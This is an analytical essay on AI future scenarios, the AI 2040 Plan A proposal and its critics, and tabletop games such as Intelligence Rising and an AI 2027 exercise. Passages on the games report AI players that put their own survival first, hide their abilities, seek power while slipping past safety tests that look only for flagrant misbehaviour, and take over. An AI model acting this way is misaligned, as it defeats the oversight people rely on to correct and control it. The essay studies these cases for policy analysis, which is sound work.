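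| Scenario for 2030 | What AI can do | Jobs | Safety and misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses limited to certain roles and sectors | Defences contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn, but many companies and countries compete at the frontier | Considerable losses | Widespread malicious use |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Some losses, many new roles | Mostly secure, under shared standards |
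| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Widespread losses, with profits going largely overseas | Generally safe |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses | AI systems with concealed goals resist control |

### What a planner can learn from a set

Suppose the Treasury wants to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, and to fund this by taxing AI companies' profits. Few people need the scheme in Slow Burn. It works well in Augmented Growth, where there are new jobs to train for. In Transformation Economy the tax raises little because most of the profits are abroad, and in Take-Off there may be hardly any jobs that AI cannot do better. Officials would learn that the scheme depends on a supply of new jobs and on profits that Britain can tax. They can make these conditional claims without knowing how likely each scenario is.

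Other policies may work in all five British scenarios. Better defences against cyberattacks are one candidate, since the Government Office for Science warns that AI-enabled attacks could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in AI's abilities. But a policy that does well in all five could still fail in a future they don't cover. The scenarios generally assume, for example, that more capable AI leads to wider use, although the Office acknowledges that legal, organisational or cultural barriers could slow the spread of even very capable AI.

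Neither team gives probabilities. CFG considered it and decided against it, and the British report puts likelihoods outside its scope. The number of scenarios reflects what each team wanted to cover, so a take-off in one of the five British scenarios does not mean that a take-off has a 20% chance. The British team added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, which raised the share of good futures in the set without any change in the outlook. CFG's arms race originally led only to acute conflict. When reviewers suggested that the two powers might settle into a long standoff instead, the team added a second ending, which increased the number of futures in its set.

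Averaging over a set has the same problem. If a policy gains 10 points in each of the two slow British scenarios and loses 10 in each of the other three, its average is −2. If the set split slow progress into four scenarios instead of two, the average over all seven would be about +1.4, and the policy would look worth adopting.

### Experiments on scenario exercises

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the psychologist Philip Tetlock's tests of whether scenarios improve judgement. In one study, experts estimated the probabilities of several futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and worked through detailed scenarios of how these might come about. Another study did the same for Japan. Experts who had worked through the scenarios gave more probability to the futures they had imagined, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 1. The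 exercises did not make the forecasts more accurate. They most harmed the forecasts of experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many different ideas and usually forecast best, because foxes could see how almost any of the stories might happen.

Quebec voted against secession in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so the result is weak evidence that a high estimate of the chance of secession was foolish. The sums are stronger evidence of error, because if the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 1, at least one of them is too high, whatever happens afterwards.

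Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed the underlying effect in 1994 with a simpler question. Stanford students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause and a 32% chance that it had an unnatural one. Other students estimated the chances of specific causes within each category.

| Natural causes | Estimate | Unnatural causes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 22% | Accident | 32% |
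| Cancer | 18% | Homicide | 10% |
| Other natural causes | 33% | Other unnatural causes | 11% |
| Sum | 73% | Sum | 53% |

The parts add up to 126%. People give a possibility more weight when somebody spells out the ways it could happen, an effect psychologists call unpacking. Rescaling the answers to 100% does not fully correct this if some possibilities have received more detail than others. If only the unnatural causes were spelled out, the totals would be 58% for natural death and 53% for unnatural death. Rescaling would then put unnatural death at 48%, compared with 36% if neither side were spelled out. A workshop that discusses four disruptive AI futures and one calm one could distort its participants' estimates in the same way.

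Paul Schoemaker's experiments, published in 1993, had a more favourable result. Business students gave ranges for quantities that mattered to a strategic problem, built scenarios, and then gave their ranges again. The ranges generally became wider. This is usually an improvement, because people's ranges tend to be far too narrow. In a study by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it more than 40% of the time. Schoemaker's result shows that the students were generally less confident after building scenarios, but it does not show that their best guesses got any closer to the truth.

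Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) asked freight transport specialists to judge long-term infrastructure investments before and after considering how these would fare in a scenario. The specialists' support for an investment rose if it did well in the scenario and fell if it did badly, although a scenario is not evidence that the future it describes will happen. Using several scenarios did not reliably make the specialists less confident, but it did move them towards more flexible investments.

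These findings are compatible, because the experiments measured different things. Working through several futures seems to make people less committed to one plan, which is what a planner wants from a scenario set. It also seems to make them worse at estimating how probable each future is. Someone who needs probabilities from the same group should collect them before anyone reads the scenarios.

### Scenario scrutiny

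A scenario can also test a single proposal. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, challenges anyone with a plan for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. Where the writer gets stuck reveals the plan's weaknesses, and the essay describes six kinds.

Some proposals are "applause lights", appeals to values that nobody opposes. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may find, when they try to describe it, that they have no idea who would do what. Others rely on a bad analogy, such as the one between AGI and earlier waves of automation. Retraining helped then because displaced workers could move into new jobs, but AGI could do the new jobs too. Still others leave their consequences unexamined. The essay quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what a country would do after beating China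 to AGI by a year. The goal of "winning the race" leaves open whether the country would hack the Chinese projects, bomb them, sell China a licence or simply enjoy the growth until China caught up.

Optimistic assumptions are harder to notice, especially when an actor in the story ignores its own interests for no stated reason. A plan may also be inconsistent, with one chapter needing something that another rules out, or it may miss the main problem. For example, the essay tests liability law against the world of AI 2027, in which the leading company has an AI that may be misaligned and a Chinese rival two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit has little influence on what the company does next. A supporter could answer that liability is meant for other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI. The essay accepts this and recommends the test mainly for grand plans.

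The essay tells writers to catch the optimistic assumptions by repeatedly asking, "Is the world in equilibrium?" Equilibrium means the same here as in a game model, but the writer checks for it by judgement, without payoffs or a proof. If two countries sign a treaty in March, the writer asks in April whether either would gain by cheating, and if so, why it doesn't. One reader objected that real leaders often act on ego or whim, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The essay allows for actors who fail to follow their interests, as long as the writer explains why.

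The best evidence for the method comes from the team's own work. While drafting their next scenario, they wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They realised that a robust agreement would need technology for verifying what happens inside data centres, and that much of it did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and they made verification a higher priority in real life. This discovery is useful because an outsider can check whether the technology exists, whatever they think of the story.

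### AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The scenario is "a recommendation, not a prediction", and in it two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised its message as slowing everything down.

*Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, explains the deal. The two governments order chip companies to sell only to licensed customers. They also trace existing chips, expecting to find 98.5% of them, and move those they find into data centres that the other side's inspectors can audit. Companies keep developing AI there, below a capability limit that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. These AIs then work, under heavy guard, on making more powerful AI safe. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a secret project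 using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to become dangerous, which limits how long the pause can last.

Alexander writes that America is wise in the story "by narrative fiat", while every other country follows its interests, even when that means trying to thwart America. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario is deliberately a bit optimistic about the choices governments make. He and his co-authors do not expect it to happen. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him, they give Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if the world adopts it.

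In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. To sign a deal, China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions the US government is least likely to make. China would see a deal that kept America ahead as containment. Inspectors cannot resolve this disagreement, because they can only check terms both governments have already accepted.

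The scenario's answer is that China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China is losing. It puts America's lead in AI at perhaps eight months and lists many industries, from batteries to industrial robots, in which China is ahead. One of the scenario's authors replied that if China did catch up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but America would have more. China would then be the reluctant side instead of America, and a deal needs both governments to want it at the same time. Kokotajlo has since changed the order of steps he favours. In the interview, recorded in late July, he says the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China as well, because Chinese developers build heavily on American progress.

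**How would they settle disputes?** In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. American regulators think this is dangerous, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other, and Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that international agreements usually exist to provide a procedure for such disputes, and that this one has none. The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to add, and that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one. That may be true, but the call ends well because the writers wanted the deal to continue, and nothing in the scene makes agreement more likely than a breakdown.

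Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that chips would pile up during the pause, so if the deal collapsed, the resumed race would be much faster and more dangerous than one that had never stopped. Friedman reports that Plan A's own estimate of the chance of collapse or serious damage to the agreement within ten years is about 48%. If the risk of catastrophe were, say, 5% when the deal holds and 50% when it fails, the overall risk would be 0.52 × 5% + 0.48 × 50%, or about 27%. On these numbers, someone who puts the risk without a deal at 70% should support Plan A and someone who puts it at 10% should oppose it, even if they agree about everything in the story.

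Under the proposed remedy, "mutually assured compute destruction", each country places new data centres where the other can destroy them, with Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so that a breakdown returns everyone to roughly where they started. Friedman thinks that vulnerable targets could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm. *Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that nuclear deterrence relies on radar that can detect a launch, whereas a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to a panel of experts who disagree.

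**Would Plan A give governments too much power?** Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that the plan's inspection system is designed to catch countries that cheat and would do little about governments that abuse it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the US government can already see into data centres and commandeer companies, and that Plan A would let the public and other countries see as much as the government does. This addresses the worry about secret research better than the worry about private conversations, because officials who now need a legal reason to demand a user's exchanges with an AI could have physical access to most of them under the plan.

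**Should all AI research be public?** In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic feared that open publication would help someone find an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He preferred punishing researchers who spread such ideas. Defenders of the plan replied that it already bans dangerous lines of research. They also asked what would keep such a deal stable if only the two governments knew of the algorithm, since each could use it in secret.

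**Is superintelligence coming at all?** Zvi Mowshowitz's survey, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, attributes much of the disagreement to this question. He thinks that people who do not expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan, since its sacrifices would then achieve very little. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he does not know whether to expect it soon. He suggests that both camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make a slowdown worth considering. This objection disputes how likely the story's premise is, while most of the other objections dispute the story itself. Plan A gives no evidence on how likely the premise is.

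Mowshowitz also reports a complaint from Richard Ngo, who helped critique the drafts, that readers cannot easily tell which events the authors want, which they merely expect, and which they dislike but included for realism. The handover of some government powers to AI in 2040 could be any of the three. In their response to Krier, the authors say they wish they had done better here, and that they wrote a separate list of assumptions to help.

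### What a successful story is worth

Krier's most general objection is that it is not very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says this is very difficult if the scenario has to be coherent, because the team kept finding that ideas they liked were inconsistent with other parts of the plan.

Both sides have a point, because physical and logistical facts constrain a scenario writer much more than people's decisions do. A writer who needs verification devices in 2029 has to explain who built them and when. But a president can plausibly accept a deal or refuse it, and the same writer chooses for both presidents. Even with physical constraints, a writer can make the story work without fixing the plan. Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, core work on verification has not started or is behind schedule, yet the scenario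 goes from immature prototypes to a count of nearly all the world's AI chips in about three years.

So failing to write a plausible story in which a plan works is stronger evidence about the plan than succeeding. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of proposed plans would work, and that skilled authors can write such a story for 95% of the plans that would work and 70% of those that would not.

| Who writes the story | Success for plans that would work | Success for plans that would not | Chance the plan works, after success | Chance the plan works, after failure |
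|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan's supporters | 95% | 70% | 37% | 7% |
| Supporters, with critics choosing the rivals' moves | 95% | 20% | 67% | 3% |

In the first row, success raises the chance that the plan works from 30% to only 37%, while failure lowers it to 7%. The AI Futures Project agrees that a plausible story is not enough. It compares the test to requiring blueprints from a construction company. A client should reject a bidder without blueprints, but would not hire a bidder just for having them.

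How strongly a failure to write a success story counts against a plan depends on the assumption that authors would find such a story for 95% of good plans. If they would miss it for half of them, the failure is much weaker evidence. AI 2040 completes the kind of robust success story that its team had abandoned for AI 2027, but only by stipulating that America makes good choices. It does not solve the geopolitical problem that led the team to abandon the earlier story.

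As the second row of the table shows, success is more informative when someone who wants the plan to fail is looking for ways to break it, because a bad plan is then much less likely to survive than when its supporters also decide how its opponents behave. Critics can do part of this on paper by asking at each turn what would happen if, for example, the president wanted to be a dictator or making AI safe were harder than expected. But the supporters still write the answers unless they give the opposing roles to other people.

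## Tabletop exercises about AI: what happens in them and what their results rest on

In a tabletop exercise, the person playing China doesn't need to make a treaty work, so she can refuse it, cheat on it or steal the American AI model, and whoever hoped for the treaty has to respond. Two such exercises are documented well enough to examine: Intelligence Rising, which academics began developing in Britain, and a game that the AI Futures Project built around AI 2027.

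Intelligence Rising grew out of a loose role-play that three researchers from Oxford and Cambridge tried in July 2017. In the early games, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) gives the final state of the world from one of these games, in which three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035, unemployment is 17.1%, a universal basic income keeps most people content, and China is preparing to build a small city on Mars. AGI exists, and sources' confidence that it is safe ranges from 25% to 75%. The facilitator decided how fast technology advanced and what the players' actions achieved, so the story depended heavily on one person's view of the world.

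The designers then added rules. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe the later game in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* and draw lessons from 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024. They call it mainly a teaching tool. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where much of the work took place, says on its *Intelligence Rising* page that the game is meant to let decision-makers "stress-test their assumptions". The designers think the game is also useful for exploring plausible futures, because the players can do almost anything.

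### A turn of Intelligence Rising

The game has four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research effort, without knowing what the other teams have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the choices at once.

A policy action can be anything the players can describe, such as a tariff, a treaty offer, a corporate takeover or a cyberattack. Teams are limited to two, so they have to decide what deserves their attention. Each team also has a budget and a score for soft, hard and cyber power. The facilitator uses these numbers to judge whether an action works, and the result can raise or lower them.

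Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on earlier ones. In most of the 43 games, the tree has one lane for AI that understands language and models the world, and another for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Both lanes advance through levels, and at the fourth, research leads either to AGI, which the game treats as a single agent pursuing goals, or to a broad collection of AI services. The designers call both outcomes "radically transformative AI", meaning technology that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

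In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, a team rolls one die for each unit of talent it has assigned to a research project to determine whether the project succeeds. If at least one six meant success, for example, a project with one unit would have a 17% chance and a project with four units a 52% chance, so concentrating talent would make success more likely but not certain.

Teams can keep a policy action or their research allocation secret. For example, the American team might ban chip exports and secretly launch a cyberattack on a Chinese company while the Chinese team offers mutual inspections. In the same turn, an American company might publicly promise more safety testing but secretly put all its talent into reaching the next level. The ban and the offer of inspections become public together, before either government can respond to the other. The facilitator decides whether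 the cyberattack worked and whether China noticed, and tells the American team privately. The Chinese team then has to decide whether its offer still stands.

The rules leave many decisions to the facilitator. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed in how they handled, for example, the nationalisation of a company or the safety of an advanced AI system. The ruling on safety can decide whether a game ends well or in catastrophe, and AI researchers themselves disagree about how safe such systems would be.

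### What the facilitators saw

Several patterns recurred across the 43 games. Teams stole model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run a trained AI system. Companies and governments formed blocs along national lines. States that were falling behind sometimes used force. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. In almost all of the earlier games that Avin and colleagues describe, players kept spending all they could on research into more advanced AI, even after previous advances had proved destabilising.

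Several of the patterns in the project's results came partly from its rules, which weakens the claim in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition.

A typical game has two governments and two companies. If each government has one of the companies on its own territory, the teams can form few blocs other than each government with its own company. The game has no Dutch maker of chip equipment for both sides to court, and no European government to offer a company a new home. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reply that power over AI is so concentrated in a few companies and states that extra players might make little difference, although they also say that a full-scale wargame with many more actors would be wise. Their reply may be right, but it relies on facts about the AI industry, not on anything that happened in the games.

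The slow governments are an even clearer case. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments act early, and they observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. This result is still somewhat informative, because the government players could have acted early and mostly didn't, or didn't do enough. But each government also had only two policy actions per turn, and in the early games a turn often covered a year or two. A real government makes far more than two decisions about technology in that time. Running the game with six policy actions per government each turn would show how much of the delay comes from the limit.

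Theft of model weights depends less on the game's design. Teams have cyber power and can make secret moves, which makes stealing easy to think of, but no rule requires it. Many groups chose this move, which suggests that it is an obvious one for a team that is behind. The facilitator decides whether a theft succeeds in the game, but security engineers would have to judge whether a real one would.

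### Who played, and who remembered

Five of the 43 games took place at conferences, all of them effective altruism conferences. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. The other 38 groups included seven from think tanks or charities, seven university courses, six student groups, six other training courses, four AI companies and two insurers. The list has no separate category for government departments. In at least 10 games, most players worked on developing or governing AI, and in another 15 most were training to do so. Groups mainly heard about the game by word of mouth, so even those who played online tended to come from circles already interested in AI risk.

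Players who worry about AI may expect races and catastrophes, and so produce them. But they are probably also unusually willing to cooperate. Avin and colleagues noticed in their early games that agreements were easier to reach when players leaned towards helping one another. If players who worry about AI raced anyway, real executives might race harder.

I̶t̶ would be a good argument if the players had been choosing for themselves. 

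Someone playing a chief executive does what she thinks a chief executive would do. Her choice to cut safety spending shows her opinion of chief executives, which worry about AI may already have shaped.

One limit of the record of the games is that the three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, all helped design the game and are authors of the paper. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of that person's own notes. Each facilitator then wrote separate answers to three questions before they grouped the answers. This kept them from copying one another at the last stage, but they had been swapping lessons for years, and they say their reflections are not independent.

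One of the three questions was what decision-makers need to be told about AI over the next ten years. People tend to answer such a question with advice, and some of the answers are based more on reading than on play. For example, the paper supports its finding that a few companies hold most of the power to steer AI mainly by citing the real market for chips and talent. The designers had noticed talented researchers gathering at the AI company DeepMind in 2019, and they built the same concentration of talent into the game.

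Facilitators completed a form after only 17 of the 43 games (40%), listing the main events and ranking eleven themes, including military threats, espionage and agreements. For the other games, the paper relies on memory and some reports to clients. If facilitators were more likely to write up exciting games, the forms would exaggerate how often exciting events happen. For example, suppose a missile strike occurred in 13 of the 43 games (30%). If facilitators wrote up 8 of those 13 but only 9 of the other 30, the forms would show a strike in 8 of 17 games (47%).

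### The pace of progress and the fear of conflict

The designers also made AI advance faster than their own median estimate, partly to make a stronger impression on players, and later came to think the faster pace was more accurate. Facilitators told players about the faster pace in every debrief. In 2019, Avin and colleagues had given further reasons for choosing a fast pace: role-play works best for large, uncertain changes, nobody can realistically act out the politics of 2050 or 2100, and decision-makers most need to prepare for change that comes soon.

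The designers choose how fast AI advances in a game, so the pace is not a result. If that pace proves realistic, the game is more relevant, but this does not confirm that the players behaved realistically. The pace can also affect the results. Avin and colleagues found that agreements came more easily when cooperation started early in a game, and faster progress leaves fewer turns in which to start. Anyone who reads the games as evidence that states fail to cooperate should ask whether the same groups would have failed with twice as many turns.

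The facilitators say that running the games made them more afraid of conflict. They watched dozens of groups reason their way towards sabotage or war and heard arguments for it that they might never have thought of. The designers wrote every part of the game except the players' choices, so seeing those choices is a legitimate reason to change one's mind.

But the facilitators could easily have become more worried even if conflict was no more likely than they had first believed. They had spent almost 200 hours on detailed stories about AI races, and the unpacking effect alone could have raised their estimates. The United States also imposed sweeping controls on chip exports during those four years, and ChatGPT set off a commercial race. Someone who followed the news without running any games might have become just as worried. The facilitators could have measured the games' effect by writing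 down a probability of conflict before their first game and after every fifth one, and comparing the changes with those of colleagues who did the same but ran no games. Even that comparison would not have shown whether the new estimate was better.

### What 17 games can rule out

Suppose, for illustration, that none of the 17 games with forms included a team that delayed deploying an advanced AI system. A reader might conclude that such delays practically never happen. If a delay has probability *p* in each game, and the games are independent, the chance of seeing none in 17 is (1 − *p*)^17. The largest *p* that still leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing none solves

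(1 − *p*)^17 = 0.05

which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/17), or about 16%. Delays could occur in nearly one game in six, and 17 games without one would still not be surprising enough to reject that rate at the usual 95% level. If the same event were absent from all 43 games, and the facilitators' memories were perfect, the limit would fall to about 7%.

The games were not fully independent, because the same three people ran them and shared ideas about how to rule. If the 17 games contained only as much information as nine independent ones, the limit would rise to about 28%.

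More games would narrow the range, but only for games like these. After 1,000 sessions with no delay, a researcher could be confident that such players, under these rules and with these facilitators, hardly ever delay. The real chance that a company would delay could still be 2% or 60%, because more sessions don't correct for a rule that rewards speed or for players who misjudge how executives behave. To find out whether a rule is responsible, researchers have to change it and compare the results, as they do in controlled wargames.

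### The AI Futures Project's game

The AI Futures Project's exercise covers a shorter and later period. Communauté montréalaise pour la sûreté, l’éthique et la gouvernance de l’IA, a Montreal community group, describes the format in the announcement for its own *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. That session starts in January 2028, just after an American company has built an AI that can code as well as its best engineers. Participants play the US government, the company's leaders and safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is truly uncertain.

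The AI 2027 exercise differs from Intelligence Rising mainly in having a player control the AIs. Steven Adler took that role in a session with about a dozen people, one of whom represented the whole AI safety community. He recounts in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that he first rolled dice to determine the AI's values. He got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests if it had to choose. The pace of AI progress was fixed in advance, so his AI grew more capable every round whatever the other players did.

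Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence and that a real one would plan better. A win by the AI player is therefore strong evidence that a smarter system could take over from the same position, but only insofar as the win depended on planning. When the AI player tries to win over a president, the facilitator has to decide how persuasive the AI is, and a generous ruling can give the player a power that no real system will have. A loss is weaker evidence of safety, since a better planner might have won.

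### A cautious America and a cautious China

One participant has described two of the project's games that differed in which government feared AI most. In the first, which resembled Plan A, the American leadership was more competent and more worried about AI than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese leadership was the competent and worried one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The American government and companies behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

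The participant argues that a pause needs American leadership, for reasons that do not depend on how either game ended. In the first game, the United States could credibly threaten to carry on and probably win the race, so China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. In the second, China had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and did not fear a takeover by AI.

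A few invented numbers can be used to check this argument. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI total 100. Without a deal, the leading country gets 90 and the other gets 10, but both get nothing if AI takes over. A worried government puts the risk of takeover at 30% without a deal and 5% with one. An unworried government sees no risk either way.

| Situation | Smallest share the US accepts | Smallest share China accepts | Left to bargain over |
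|---|---|---|---|
| Only the US is worried, and the US leads | 66 | 10 | 24 |
| Only China is worried, and the US leads | 90 | 7 | 3 |
| Only China is worried, and they are level (50 each without a deal) | 50 | 37 | 13 |

In the first row, the American government expects 0.7 × 90 = 63 without a deal. With a deal it has a 95% chance of receiving its share, so it accepts anything above 63 ÷ 0.95, or about 66. China expects 10 without a deal and accepts anything more, so there is plenty of room for agreement.

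The second row still leaves a little room for a deal, which the participant's argument omits. China could get a pause by accepting a share between 7 and 10, no more than it would get by losing the race safely. In the game, China could not do this because its instructions made American dominance unacceptable. So the failure depends on assuming both that America is unworried and that China refuses to be dominated. A Chinese government that feared extinction much more than dominance might take the bad deal.

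The third row shows how much the result depends on the American lead. If the two countries were level, a worried China could offer the United States more than half and still come out ahead. Critics doubt that China is losing as clearly as Plan A claims, and their doubts apply here too. Evidence about chips and models, unlike another run of the game, can help settle that question.

The two endings are weak evidence that it matters which government is worried. Even if it made no difference, and each game had an even chance of ending in a pause, there would be a one in four chance of a pause in the first game and none in the second. The games may also have differed in their players, dice rolls and AI goals. In the first, the American role was to lead an agreement, so a pause was nearly part of the instructions. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played the second game more aggressively.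 That game began only about nine months before superintelligence. At one to three months per turn, China had between three and nine turns to persuade a government and a company that did not want to listen.

### What the games can add

A single session can still reveal a move that nobody had considered. Others can then examine the move on its merits, so for this purpose it hardly matters that the players were unrepresentative or played only once.

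In the second game, for example, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power, which suddenly made Taiwan more important. If the world has 100 units of AI chips and Taiwan makes 4 a month, a month's production adds 4% to the total, but it adds 20% if strikes have destroyed 80 of those units. A planner considering attacks on data centres should therefore also consider who will control the chip factories afterwards. The participant noticed that a far more efficient AI design could have the same effect without any missiles if it needed a new kind of chip.

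In another of the project's games, all the AIs were misaligned, but they refused to build something smarter because they doubted they could control it. In another, the Western AI had good intentions but kept hiding its abilities. The Western players were horrified and assumed it was hostile, until its player explained afterwards that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. The first game offers a reason why a dangerous AI might hold back, and the second shows that hiding abilities is poor proof of bad intentions, but neither establishes how real AIs will behave.

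Games can also expose conflicts between plans that look sound separately. In "Optimal China", American companies' safety tests looked for flagrant misbehaviour, but the AI sought power within certain ethical limits, so it never did what the tests were looking for. It was also supposed to follow a published specification that ranked principles such as human rights above obedience to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). But when a power struggle broke out inside a company, control of the AI depended partly on who was physically at the computers writing those instructions. A company could immediately check its own procedures for both weaknesses.

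The facilitator limits what players can learn from such discoveries, because a new strategy needs a ruling within minutes. One participant in an AI Futures game wished he could trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative plans instead of depending on quick, improvised decisions. It is safer for players to treat a ruling as a question to investigate later than as the answer to whether the strategy would work.

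The designers most want to change the players' minds. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he hoped to bring Intelligence Rising to members of the Trump administration to help them see the need for coordination. Adler says that one afternoon changed how he thinks about AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues rightly leave the game's effect on players to a separate study, because a facilitator's impression that players were engaged does not measure that effect.

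Such a study would need to ask players for their views before the game, immediately afterwards and some months later, and compare them with a group that spent the same four or five hours reading and discussing a briefing. The best length for a game is also still a matter of opinion. Gruetzemacher says that attempts to make Intelligence Rising much shorter have not worked, while the participant who complained about improvised rulings thought he had learned about as much from a different exercise that took 90 minutes as from an AI Futures game that took more than six hours.

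## What wargaming's longer record and controlled wargames show

People have long argued about whether crisis games teach players something true or only make a strong impression on them. *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) reprints papers that the three sent one another through RAND's internal mail in 1964. A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) explains why such games appealed to Cold War researchers. A nuclear crisis would have two main adversaries, go straight to the top leaders, and be so unlike earlier wars that history offered little guidance. Much the same is true of a race to AGI.

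Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won a Nobel prize, defended wargaming in a 1987 essay. He wrote that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling: a person cannot draw up a list of things*, 2020).

A colleague who reads the analyst's draft can also think of something new, so this argument supports involving a second person, but not yet running a game. In his 1964 papers, Schelling required a game to have at least two groups that decide separately, neither of which knows everything the other is planning. He argued that misunderstanding, bargaining and intimidation actually arise only under those conditions. He compared the designer to someone who has hidden a face in a drawing and can't judge how hard it is to find because he already knows where it is. Suppose an American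 team halts a training run as a goodwill gesture. The American players know why they did it, but a Chinese team that doesn't may conclude that the run has failed and that this is the time to press ahead.

A Horse of Peas also summarises Robert Levine's objections. People who play through one plausible crisis may come to think it probable, because the crises they did not play never become as real to them. He called the scenarios "ersatz history" and the players "ersatz people", since the designer guesses at the events and the players differ from the leaders they represent. A game's results may therefore be what the designer and players brought to it. Levine also warned that if a report phrases a game's result as a policy conclusion, "there is a substantial chance that it will be so read".

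William Jones answered the complaint about ersatz history by saying that a designer could start from current news and add only future equipment. He expected the disputes over Cyprus and between Israel and the Arab states to last into the 1970s, and they did. This method suits AI scenarios less well, because AI may change what the disputes are about.

RAND's earlier games support Levine's worry about who builds and plays a game. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), in the 1950s RAND's mathematicians and social scientists each ran simulations of the Cold War. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Both groups worked at RAND and studied the same rivalry, so the difference probably came from the games' designs, their players or both.

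Levine's objections matter most when someone treats a game's ending as likely, or as a reason to adopt a policy. They matter little when people use a game only to discover new moves, since others can check those moves for themselves.

### Three famous cases

The best-known testimony for wargaming comes from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. In a later lecture at the Naval War College, quoted by Compton and colleagues, he recalled that officers there had played out a war with Japan in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks.

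The navy had also acted on what it learned. At the college in the early 1920s, Commander Roscoe MacFall arranged his model fleet in circles around its most valuable ships. Nimitz, a fellow student, then tried the formation at sea, and American carrier groups used it in the Pacific war. Games also led Captain Joseph Reeves to think that a carrier's strength lay in how many planes it could launch at once. When he took command of the fleet's aircraft, he tripled the number of planes on the carrier Langley. In both cases officers got an idea from games and the fleet tested it. Murphy places games in what Perla calls a "cycle of research", alongside exercises and mathematical analysis.

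Murphy also rightly sees "a degree of hyperbole" in Nimitz's remark. In August 1942 Japanese cruisers sank four Allied heavy cruisers in a night battle off Savo Island, helped by torpedoes whose range American officers had badly underestimated. Playing more wargames could not have corrected that mistake, because the games' designers set the torpedoes' range themselves.

American officials and officers played two of the Sigma wargames on Vietnam in 1964 and anticipated much of what later happened, but the games had very little effect on policy. According to an article in Nautilus, players in the first game expected a bombing offensive to provoke loud protest in the United States and abroad. In the second, set six months in the future, North Vietnam countered every American move despite its losses, and the players found no plausible path to military victory. President Johnson's government still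 began sustained bombing and landed combat troops in March 1965. American forces left in 1973 without winning, and more than 58,000 Americans died in the war.

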